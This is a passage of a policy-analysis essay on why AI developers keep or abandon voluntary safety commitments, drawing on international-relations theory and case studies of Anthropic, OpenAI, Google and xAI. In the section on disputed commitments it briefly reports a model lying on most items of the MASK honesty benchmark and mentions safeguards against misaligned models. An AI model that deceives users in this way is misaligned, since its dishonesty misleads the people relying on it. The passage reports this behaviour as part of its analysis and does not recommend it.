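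This is the earlier formula in more detail, with some letters changed. The gain g replaces the cost of waiting, previously written L, and q × R replaces the outside penalty F. L now includes other people's losses if the developer minds them, so w covers only its wish not to break the rule, whatever the consequences.

Let the gain be 100, in millions of dollars. The chance of detection is 40 percent and the penalty 100, so the expected penalty is 40. The developer thinks that breaking the rule adds 1 percent to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost it 5,000, so it expects to lose 50 that way. It puts no weight on the rule itself. That makes 90 against a gain of 100, and it breaks the rule. Any one of four changes would reverse the decision:

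| Change | Expected penalty | Expected loss from catastrophe | Weight on the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| R rises from 100 to 150 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 110 |
| d rises from 0.01 to 0.014 | 40 | 70 | 0 | 110 |
| L rises from 5,000 to 7,000 | 40 | 70 | 0 | 110 |
| w rises from 0 to 20 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 110 |

The higher penalty is a material incentive, the higher estimate of risk is a belief, and the weight on the rule is a new fundamental interest. A rise in L is harder to classify. The developer may now care more about strangers, which is a change in a fundamental interest, or a court may have made the developer liable for more of the damage, which is a material incentive. We assume here that the developer cares more.

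In all four cases the developer keeps the rule, and by the same margin, so counting kept promises across the industry would reveal nothing about why developers kept them.

Real developers probably have several reasons at once. Suppose R rises only to 120, d to 0.011 and w to 7. The total is again 110 (48 + 55 + 7). Any two of these changes would be enough to bring the total above 100, but one alone would not. It then makes little sense to ask which of them caused the developer to comply. One can still ask how much each contributed, and what would happen if one of them disappeared.

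### Remove the penalty, then change the evidence

One test is to give each of the four developers a chance to break a similar rule for a gain of 60, with no risk of detection. Because q is then zero, the size of the penalty doesn't matter. The developer that had complied because of the higher penalty now expects a loss of 50, which is less than the gain, so it breaks the rule. The other three expect a loss of 70, so they comply.

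This distinguishes the penalty from the other explanations, but it doesn't distinguish a belief from a changed interest. Now suppose new research shows that the danger is smaller, and every developer accepts an estimate of 0.005 for d.

| Developer | No detection, old evidence, gain 60 | No detection, new evidence, gain 40 | No detection, new evidence, gain 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher penalty (R = 150) | 50, breaks | 25, breaks | 25, breaks |
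| Higher estimate of risk (d = 0.014 at first) | 70, keeps | 25, breaks | 25, breaks |
| Greater concern about a catastrophe (L = 7,000) | 70, keeps | 35, breaks | 35, keeps |
| Weight on the rule itself (w = 20) | 70, keeps | 45, keeps | 45, keeps |

At a gain of 30, the developer that values the rule itself and the one that cares more about a catastrophe both keep the rule. At 40, only the developer that values the rule itself does. The developer that had complied because of its higher estimate of risk no longer has a reason to comply, so it breaks the rule at both gains, as does the one that feared the penalty.

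These results depend on knowing what each developer believes. Suppose a fifth developer, with L at 5,000 and w at zero, distrusts the new research and lowers its estimate only to 0.009. Its expected loss is 45, so it keeps the rule in the same situations as the developer with w at 20. An observer who assumed everyone had accepted the research would wrongly conclude that this developer had internalised the norm, when it kept the rule only because it doubted the research.

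An observer therefore needs to measure beliefs separately, for example from internal risk assessments, staff forecasts or board papers, preferably written before anyone knew how much a delay would cost. Later estimates are less reliable, because people who want to launch have a motive to find the risk small. If that motive lowers the estimate, the developer's interests have shaped its beliefs, and the estimate is no longer an independent cause of the decision.

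Another difficulty is that outsiders can only study breaches that have been detected. These can still be useful evidence, because q is the chance of detection as the developer saw it at the time. Leaked messages, court documents and later audits can reveal what a company did when it expected nobody to find out.

### When restraint stops helping

The risk d that a developer's own breach would add depends on what its rivals do. If they have already released equally dangerous models, one more may add very little. If d falls to 0.001, the developer with L at 7,000 expects to lose only 7 by breaking the rule, so it will break it for a gain of 10 if nobody can detect the breach. It cares as much about a catastrophe as it did before, but now believes that its own restraint does little to prevent one.

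The developer with w at 20 has a total of 25 in the same situation and keeps the rule. A developer's response to its rivals' conduct can therefore show whether it cares about outcomes or about its own conduct, but not whether it cares about outcomes or only about profit. A developer that cares about outcomes may drop the rule on the same day as one that cares only about profit, so dropping the rule does not show that a developer never cared.

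The estimate could even become negative. Leaders who think a careful company at the front of the race makes a catastrophe less likely will also think that falling behind makes one more likely. The more they worry about a catastrophe, the more reason they have to break the rule. Their belief about falling behind is also convenient for a company that wants to launch, which is another reason to look for evidence that its leaders held it before it became useful.

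### Eight predictions

The model covers only some of the situations in which the explanations differ, and the table adds several others. Each column describes a developer that complies for only one of these reasons.

| Situation | Incentives | Beliefs | Changed interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can observe its conduct | Breaks the rule | Keeps it while it thinks the danger is real | Keeps it |
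| Keeping the rule costs more | Breaks it once the gain exceeds the expected penalty | Breaks it once the gain exceeds its own expected loss | Holds out longer, and may hardly respond to cost if it values the rule itself |
| Rivals defect | Follows if waiting now loses too many customers | Follows if its restraint no longer lowers the risk | Follows if it values only the outcome, but not if it values its own conduct |
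| New evidence shows less risk | Carries on while the penalty remains | Relaxes | Relaxes less if it values the outcome, and not at all if it values the rule |
| The government repeals a penalty | Stops complying | Carries on, unless it takes the repeal as news about the risk | Carries on |
| It explains itself in private and in public | Mentions safety in public and penalties or customers in private | Gives the same estimate of the risk in both | Gives the same principle in both |
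| It has broken the rule itself | Hides the breach, or does just enough to avoid punishment | Corrects it if the breach was dangerous | Admits and repairs it even if nobody would have found out |
| A new case arises that the rule does not cover | Waits until a penalty applies | Takes precautions if it thinks the risk is similar | Applies the principle without being asked |

The rising-cost row shows only the combined strength of a developer's reasons for keeping the rule, since all four developers in the model give it up once the gain from breaking it passes 110. A developer that holds out at a gain of 105 might face a large penalty or have a strong conscience. The row helps an observer tell which only if they already know the penalty and the developer's estimate of the risk. The value-rational actor that Hasenclever and colleagues describe is an exception, since it would keep the rule even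 when the gain far exceeded any plausible penalty.

Repealing a law is often the most practical test, because it publicly removes the penalty. If federal law overrode the state laws on AI safety, for example, anyone could see which developers kept publishing frameworks and incident reports. A developer might continue because its customers had come to expect the reports, so an observer would have to check for other incentives. The repeal could also change beliefs if developers' leaders took it as a sign that officials had studied the danger and found it small.

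Without a test of this kind, years of good conduct can look like internalisation. *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* (Schimmelfennig, 2005) gives a rationalist account of how norms of human rights and democracy spread in Central and Eastern Europe. Schimmelfennig argues that countries that had violated these norms came to comply lastingly only if the European Union and NATO made compliance a condition of membership. Some officials may well have come to believe in the norms, but on his account their belief would not have been enough to produce lasting compliance without the reward of membership.

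The last row separates developers that have come to care about a rule's purpose from those that have come to care only about following the rule. Suppose a rule requires tests before public release, and a developer starts using a powerful model internally, where the rule does not apply. A developer that cares about the rule's purpose will probably test that model too, while one that cares only about the rule may see no reason to. A developer can follow a rule faithfully, even when doing so is burdensome and nobody is watching, and still not care much about what the rule is for.

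### Asking people for their reasons

Besides observing behaviour, researchers can ask people why they acted as they did. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel (2001) tried this in *Why Comply?*, which looked at how Germany and Ukraine responded to European norms on citizenship. The Council of Europe, a regional organisation that promotes human rights, had encouraged its members to accept dual citizenship and protect minorities. Checkel wanted to know whether pressure or persuasion led officials and campaigners to comply.

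Checkel interviewed 85 people who took part in these debates, some of them twice to see whether their answers changed. Those who had met in small groups ranked four descriptions he gave them of what happened there: coercion, bargaining, copying others, and persuasion. They also said whether their ranking had changed over time. He then compared their answers with press coverage, specialist publications and confidential Council of Europe documents.

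Checkel reasoned that someone who only pretended to have changed their mind would probably give different reasons in other settings, while someone who had copied others would have few reasons to give. He found that calculation and social pressure explained more in Germany, where an ethnic idea of citizenship had been part of the law since 1913. Persuasion explained more in Ukraine, a new state with many inexperienced officials. He presents the two cases as a check on whether his theory is plausible, not as a rigorous test of it.

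A researcher could use the same method to study AI developers, comparing a company's announcement of a delay with its board minutes and internal messages, and interviewing the decision-makers before and after a costly launch. But consistent reasons are weaker evidence at a company than in a ministry. Lawyers may warn executives that a court could read their messages, so a careful executive will write in private what she would say in public. Researchers also cannot use consistency to tell a belief from a changed interest, because someone who sincerely thinks the risk is 6 percent will give that reason everywhere.

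Checkel's theory suggests where to look for persuasion. He expects it to work better when people face a new and uncertain situation and have few settled beliefs that conflict with the message. It also helps if the persuader has authority in a group the listeners belong to or want to join, argues seriously instead of lecturing, and speaks in private, away from politics.

Leaders of AI companies face a new and uncertain situation, but many founders have held strong views on AI risk for years, so executives who came to the subject late may be easier to persuade. A respected researcher in a closed meeting should be more persuasive than a senator at a televised hearing. If executives changed their minds mostly after hearings and threats of legislation, and hardly ever after private arguments with colleagues, incentives would be the more likely explanation.

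Few people seem to have studied AI in this way. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) judged in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that existing research on the subject was mainly descriptive or aimed at policy, rather than designed to test theories.

### Learning a role or accepting a reason

People may stop calculating whether following a norm benefits them without changing what they want. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, describes three ways an institution can get its members to follow its norms: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion (persuading them that a norm is right). Members may end up internalising new roles or new interests, which political scientists often call Type I and Type II socialisation respectively.

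In Type I, a person learns what others expect of someone in her position and does it without weighing the consequences each time. A new head of testing learns that people in her job do not sign off on a model until its tests are complete, so she does not either. She does not have to agree with the rule or even think about it. In Type II, she accepts that the rule is right and would defend it if the company proposed dropping it.

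Both types would appear in the model as a positive w, because both lead her to keep the rule when nobody is watching and breaking it would benefit her. A change of role should reveal the difference. If she moves to a company that routinely releases models before testing is complete, a head of testing who had only learned a role will probably learn the new one, while one who accepted the reasons for the rule will object, or at least be unhappy. Checkel (2017), in *Socialization and violence*, raises the same issue for armed groups, gangs and armies, and notes that norms vary in how long they last after a person leaves the group.

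A company can replace its leaders or reorganise. If a testing rule survives because people in certain jobs follow it without thinking, abolishing those jobs may end the rule without anyone deciding to give it up.

### What a breach proves

So far, keeping the rule has counted as evidence that a norm has influence, and breaking it as evidence that it does not. The political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie argued in 1986 that a breach is not reliable evidence against a norm. A physical law is refuted if things do not behave as it predicts, but a norm is a standard for what people ought to do, so a breach does not refute it. Drunk driving does not refute the norm against it, and might not even if half the population drove drunk. Whether breaches count against a norm depends partly on how other people judge them and respond.

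Kratochwil and Ruggie give an example from trade. After the unrest of May 1968, the French government imposed emergency measures against imports and asked its trading partners for sympathy and understanding. It got both, although the rules of the trade regime gave it no real basis for the measures. Kratochwil and Ruggie thought that the request and the reply revealed more about the regime than the measures did, because France had treated the rule as something it needed to be excused from. Someone who looked only at behaviour would record an unpunished violation and conclude that the regime was weakening.

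A developer that releases a model before finishing its tests could likewise deny any obligation to finish them, or it could explain what went wrong, apologise and promise to finish them. Its rivals could object or quietly release early too. If the developer apologises and its rivals object, the norm probably still holds. Kratochwil and Ruggie would rely on behaviour alone only when breaches are widespread and persistent and nobody offers an excuse.

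However, the strength of a norm does not reveal the motives of any one developer. A company that cares nothing for a strong industry norm will still apologise convincingly for breaking it if customers expect an apology. Kratochwil and Ruggie accept that people can manipulate what they say, and recommend treating such statements with the same caution as other evidence. An apology is more informative when the developer loses something by making it. A developer that reports a breach nobody else knew about, or withdraws a profitable model to finish the tests, gives better evidence of what it wants than one that expresses regret after a newspaper publishes the story.

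Some breaches are unintentional. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) describe the managerial school, a group of scholars who think states seldom break treaties on purpose. These scholars blame vague wording, a lack of capacity, and social or economic changes that governments cannot control. A developer might likewise miss a testing deadline because it has too few qualified testers, or because its framework does not define a completed test. Neither cause would reveal much about what the developer wants, although a company that stays short of testers for years has presumably chosen to.

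### Can choices reveal beliefs and wants separately?

An economist might object that the model assumes too much. An observer sees only choices, and different underlying numbers can produce the same choices.

The objection is partly right. Suppose an observer can find the largest gain that each developer will refuse when there is no chance of detection. For the developer whose w is 20, that threshold is 70 under the old evidence (0.01 × 5,000 + 20). Now suppose new research halves every developer's estimate of the risk, and this developer's threshold falls to 45. Since halving the estimate lowered the threshold by 25, the expected loss from a catastrophe must have been 50, and the remaining 20 is the weight on the rule. The observer can therefore work out w without knowing the estimate, but does need to know that it halved.

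The other two developers are harder to tell apart. One has a higher estimate of the danger, with d at 0.014 and L at 5,000, and the other minds the danger more, with d at 0.01 and L at 7,000. Both start with a threshold of 70, and if their estimates halve, both thresholds fall to 35. No choice of this kind can separate them, because each choice depends only on d multiplied by L. The earlier test separated them only by assuming that both had accepted the same final estimate of 0.005.

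The usual way to separate a developer's beliefs from its interests is to offer it a bet. If it will pay up to $1.40 for a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, it seems to put the chance at 1.4 percent, provided that a dollar is worth as much to it after a catastrophe as before. Suppose instead that it expects to be close to bankruptcy by then, with most of its money going to creditors, so that a dollar is worth only half as much to it. Even if it still puts the chance at 1.4 percent, it will pay only 70 cents, the same as a developer that puts the chance at 0.7 percent and values the dollar in full. Economists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of a reward depends on the state of the world in which it arrives. The problem is especially severe for catastrophes, since the winner of the bet might not be able to collect at all.

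Researchers can partly solve this problem by asking people for their estimates directly, or by having them forecast smaller events, such as whether the next model will pass a certain biology test. A dollar is worth about the same to people whether or not the model passes, so bets on such events should reveal their beliefs fairly well. If someone expects each new model to be more dangerous than their colleagues expect, they probably also think a catastrophe is more likely.

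The problem is serious when the question is whether a developer fears a catastrophe more or cares about it more. It is less serious when the question is whether the developer values the rule itself, because only w remains when the danger and the penalty both approach zero. But real developers seldom face rules of that kind, since a rule that everyone thought pointless would be unlikely to last long enough to test.

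### Did the norm change anyone?

Suppose an observer overcomes these difficulties and finds that developers who signed a safety commitment keep it even when nobody is watching and it is to their disadvantage. The commitment may still have had no effect on them, because developers choose what to sign and may have signed only what they already intended to do.

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who has supported budget cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district without cuts. Musicians in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. To learn anything from the number of mistakes, she would have to account for how hard the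 music was.

States likewise avoid signing treaties that they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They accept the managerial school's finding that states mostly comply without much enforcement, but they think this is because most treaties require only modest changes, so a state gains little by cheating even if nobody punishes it.

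In their model of tariffs, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each need only threaten two periods of high tariffs after a breach. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and require longer punishments. Even the threat of high tariffs forever can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The two countries could therefore learn very little from a perfect record with the shallow treaty about what would happen under a deeper one.

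This applies strongly to AI, because each developer writes its own framework. In the model, a rule that costs the developer 5 to keep has a g of 5, and every developer would keep it, even the original one, which breaks the rule when g is 100. To judge the norm's effect, an observer has to estimate what a developer would have done without it. For instance, commercial customers already want to know that a model is reliable, so developers would probably do some of the testing in their frameworks anyway.

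Selection can also create a large difference between developers who sign an agreement and those who do not. Suppose twelve of twenty developers would test their models with or without an agreement, and the other eight would not test in either case. If only the twelve sign, every signatory tests and nobody else does, even though the agreement has changed no one's behavior. The political scientist Jana von Stein distinguished treaties that constrain their members from treaties that screen them. In 2005 she studied governments that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments abroad, and concluded that the promise itself had little effect once she accounted for governments' reasons for making it.

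The same mistake is common in research on individuals. Checkel (2013), in *Socialization and Organized Political Violence*, notes that many studies of armies credited military life with teaching recruits values they already held when they enlisted. To avoid this, a researcher has to measure people's values on arrival and again later. For a developer's staff, that would mean asking new employees how they would handle an untested model, asking them again after two years, and recording who had left in the meantime.

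A version of the selection argument appeared in the online debate over Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to scale back its unilateral commitments. One commenter thought AI companies were unlikely ever to pause only because their own policy required it. If they did pause, it would be because they thought it was a good idea, for the same reasons that had led them to write the policy, which on this view reflects what they already wanted.

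A critic replied that this misses the purpose of a commitment. Retaliating against a nuclear attack may do a country no good once the attack has come, but threatening to retaliate may prevent the attack, though only if the enemy believes the threat. A developer's promise to stop might similarly slow a race before it starts, if rivals are sure that the developer will keep it even when stopping looks pointless. Such a promise requires either a heavy penalty or a large w. Concern about outcomes would not be enough, because a developer motivated only by that concern would carry on once stopping looked pointless.

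The two commenters disagree about what a promise could have achieved, and the record of kept promises cannot settle that. Better evidence would come from developers whose costs rose unexpectedly after they signed, since they could not have allowed for this when they chose what to promise. Another useful test would be whether companies that joined for an outside reason, such as government pressure, came to do more than the pressure required.

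Screening can be useful too. If only careful developers sign a demanding commitment, rivals and customers learn who is careful. That changes their beliefs, and perhaps their behaviour, even though the commitment has not changed the developers who signed it. A commitment that places no burden on signatories cannot do this, because careless developers will sign it as well.

### Are the two approaches really rivals?

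All of these tests assume that rationalism and strong cognitivism make competing predictions. James Fearon, a leading rationalist, and Alexander Wendt, who wrote a central strong cognitivist account of cooperation, questioned that assumption in a 2002 chapter they wrote together. According to the summary in *James Fearon and Alexander Wendt. 2002. Rationalism v. Constructivism* (Taylor 2010), they recommend treating the two approaches as tools for asking different questions rather than as rival claims about the world. In its purest form, neither approach makes many interesting predictions.

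Fearon and Wendt think the usual contrast misdescribes rationalism. Rationalism holds that people act on their desires and beliefs, but those desires need not be selfish or material. They can include wanting to keep a rule because it is right. In the model, w represents this desire, alongside the penalty and the expected loss, and a rationalist can work with it without difficulty. Fearon and Wendt see a real conflict only with "thick" rationalism, which assumes that actors never want to follow a norm for its own sake, so w is always zero.

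They also doubt that people follow norms only because it pays or only because it is right. For example, the United States does not annex Canada, which could be because annexation would cause trouble or because it would be wrong. The same officials may act for both reasons, and either reason would lead to the same conduct.

Much of this seems right, and it limits what the table of predictions can establish. If a developer still follows a rule even in secret after the danger has turned out to be small, that is evidence against thick rationalism but not against rationalism in general, because a rationalist can explain the behavior by assigning the developer a larger w.

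The tests are still useful despite this objection, because a lawmaker who wants to predict the effects of a repeal needs to know how large w is, whatever theory it belongs to. Checkel makes a related point about explanations from self-interest. A clever analyst can nearly always invent one after the event, by supposing a hidden penalty or a worry about reputation, but should still have to show that it fits the actors' real motives better than the alternatives do.

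The remaining difference is that only strong cognitivists try to explain where w comes from. A single decision cannot show this, because a developer whose founders always valued testing and one that learned to value it from its peers would now behave the same way. To attribute w to the shared norm, one would need evidence that the developer once broke safety rules when it could get away with it, that it stopped after working alongside others who kept them, and that neither new leaders nor new staff explain the change.

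## What did companies do when keeping a safety commitment became costly?

Anthropic promised more than most AI developers about when it would stop, so its record is the best place to see what happens when a promise becomes burdensome. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels required for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work falls behind.

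Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct a common impression that the pause was binding.

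### Changes before the first test

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company changed several details of the policy before any of its models needed the third level, ASL-3. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that frequent testing had displaced thorough testing. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to work out the tests for each level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders (skilled employees who might steal a model).

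About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had still not kept its 2023 promise to define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic later added that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4.

Each change had a sensible reason and made the policy easier to keep. The change about insiders is the most awkward, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it. The company argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal the model added little to that danger. A developer would make this change if it had learned where the danger came from, but also if it could not meet the old standard in time.

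Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards while still unsure that the model needed them. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 and later led the policy's rewrite, credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse than they would otherwise have been. Putting the safeguards in place required help from busy people in many departments, and a public goal backed by the leadership made it hard for them to refuse. But the burden on the company was modest, and the policy's later levels would have required much more.

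### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 and removed the promise to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones, but it now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if its competitors have them or it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it now only recommends protection against theft by the best-resourced attackers.

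Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one stops while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the responsible one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

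Whether this argument is right depends on how much more dangerous a careful developer's rivals would become if it stopped, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose the careful developer's models add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 3, for a total of 4. If the careful developer stops, its own point disappears, but its rivals may become more dangerous because it no longer gives them safety methods to copy or an example to live up to. Stopping alone makes the world safer if the rivals' share rises to 3.5, but more dangerous if it rises to 4.5. Anthropic's argument requires something like the second figure, which is also the more profitable one for the company to believe.

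Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Karnofsky on a further reason, the "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would trigger the next level. Finding that they had those abilities would have required a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not think the pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, but Karnofsky was defending the new policy and had little reason to invent the pressure.

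His account makes it harder to treat Anthropic's beliefs as independent of its interests. The people who interpreted the tests knew that finding a danger could halt the company. Removing the pause should make it easier for them to report a danger honestly, but the company may then do less about it.

Karnofsky presents the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws, and says he had pushed for it for about a year. He says that neither new alarm about current models nor a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted it. If his account is right, Anthropic learned something about how to pursue its interests, in particular that a promise it could not realistically keep distorted its own risk assessments. Its fundamental interests could have stayed the same.

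### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still includes three commitments that depend on what other companies do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

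| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
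| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to pause.

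The second promise is also hard to trigger. Suppose five competitors all have excellent safeguards, and Anthropic has an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, it will have evidence for all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The promise would then usually not apply, even though every company was careful. Better monitoring would make it apply more often.

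OpenAI had adopted its own competitor clause ten months before version 3.0. Fortune (2025) quotes its statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment.

Anthropic attached conditions to this excuse as well. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to seek regulation. Anthropic must also acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

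A company interested only in profit could accept all three promises. It loses little by waiting when no competitor is close behind, and it loses few customers by matching safeguards that every competitor already has. But a developer that wanted only to prevent a catastrophe might make the same promises, because its restraint does the most good when no careless company can overtake it.

### Which kind of developer would have done this?

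The same difficulty affects most of Anthropic's record:

| What Anthropic did | A developer that wants profit | A developer that wants a safe outcome | A developer that values keeping the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied ASL-3 safeguards while unsure they were needed | Plausible, since the cost was modest | Expected | Expected |
| Dropped the promise to pause | Expected, since keeping it could become very expensive | Expected if it thought stopping alone would not help | Surprising, unless it saw the exception as part of the rule |
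| Announced the change before any model had forced it to choose | Plausible, since a sudden breach would look worse | Plausible, since rivals and governments could plan for it | Plausible, since it avoids breaking the rule in secret |
| Kept the safeguards it already had | Plausible while customers and officials expected them | Expected | Expected |

The second row is moderate evidence against the developer that values the rule itself, and no other row counts against any of the three. The evidence is only moderate because someone at Anthropic who had read the footnote could believe that the rule had always allowed for careless competitors and that version 3.0 just made this explicit.

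Critics have mostly favored the interpretation in the first column. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promises, but thinks it broke promises people had relied on and made later coordination between companies and governments harder. His objection would hold even if Anthropic's motives were good, because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do.

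Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. They had already doubted that the company would pause. They argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should push hard for regulation, and they thought Anthropic's efforts in early 2026 fell short of that. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing and legal power to block dangerous models. This is more consistent with the company's argument, although a profit-seeking company can also benefit from rules that bind every competitor.

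### Disputed commitments at OpenAI, Google and xAI

Other companies have kept a commitment on paper but interpreted it in a way that let a product go ahead. Gallagher describes several cases. The Midas Project looks for violations, so its list cannot show how often companies keep their commitments, but it includes the companies' replies.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as its first with "High" ability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, the company's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. In response to criticism, it said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for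 long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, found the wording clear.

Google's framework calls for a new risk evaluation after a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluation applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run extra tests and found the model safe. Seven days after the update, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and documented it separately. Gallagher infers that Deep Think was already running on the newer model, though the dates alone do not prove it.

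xAI's case is the easiest to judge because the company set a numerical limit. In August 2025, it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it only talks. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time. xAI may have made that model more honest because of the limit, or only honest enough to pass.

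In all three cases, the company judged its own compliance and chose the reading of the rule that allowed the release. A developer that cared about the rule's purpose would have asked whether the model posed the danger the rule was meant to prevent, whatever the wording. On the public record, none of the companies made that question the focus of its response, although Google eventually mentioned extra tests. This fits the incentives account best. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because staff at each company may have thought the particular model harmless and seen the rule as a formality.

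However, each company claimed to have followed its framework rather than saying that it did not matter, so each still thought it owed an explanation.

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher complains that this framework is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and that it sets out tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says in the voluntary policy that it wants to keep that document focused on the worst risks and meet other legal requirements elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also written for legal compliance, notes that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds.

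The separate documents show that these companies publish more than the law requires, so fear of a fine cannot be their only motive. They may publish the extra material to protect their reputations.

### What do the compliance scores measure?

Collections of breaches leave out the promises that companies kept. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to cover both in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They developed a detailed scoring scheme from the eight 2023 commitments and used it to score sixteen companies on what they had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero.

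These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret, perhaps for good security reasons, would get a zero. A high score could equally reflect things the company would have done without any commitment. The differences between companies are still informative, because all of them had made public promises to the same government, and a shared norm that affected them equally would not leave some so far behind.

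The Future of Life Institute's index, which relies on the judgement of outside experts, recorded fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. This is what one would expect if companies were responding to penalties. However, the institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and a grade for a document is weak evidence of what the company will do under pressure.

Anthropic now also grades itself in public. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal system that would find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, almost three months early. So a company can meet a goal without any threat to stop training. But Anthropic had chosen goals it thought it could achieve and was moderately confident about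 this one, so its success does not show that it would keep a promise when doing so hurt the company.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have also given up time and sales for safety, most often in 2026. In April of that year, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, partly because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The danger was mainly to people who were not Anthropic's customers, so withholding the model is a better test of the company's motives than withholding one with a fault that would annoy customers.

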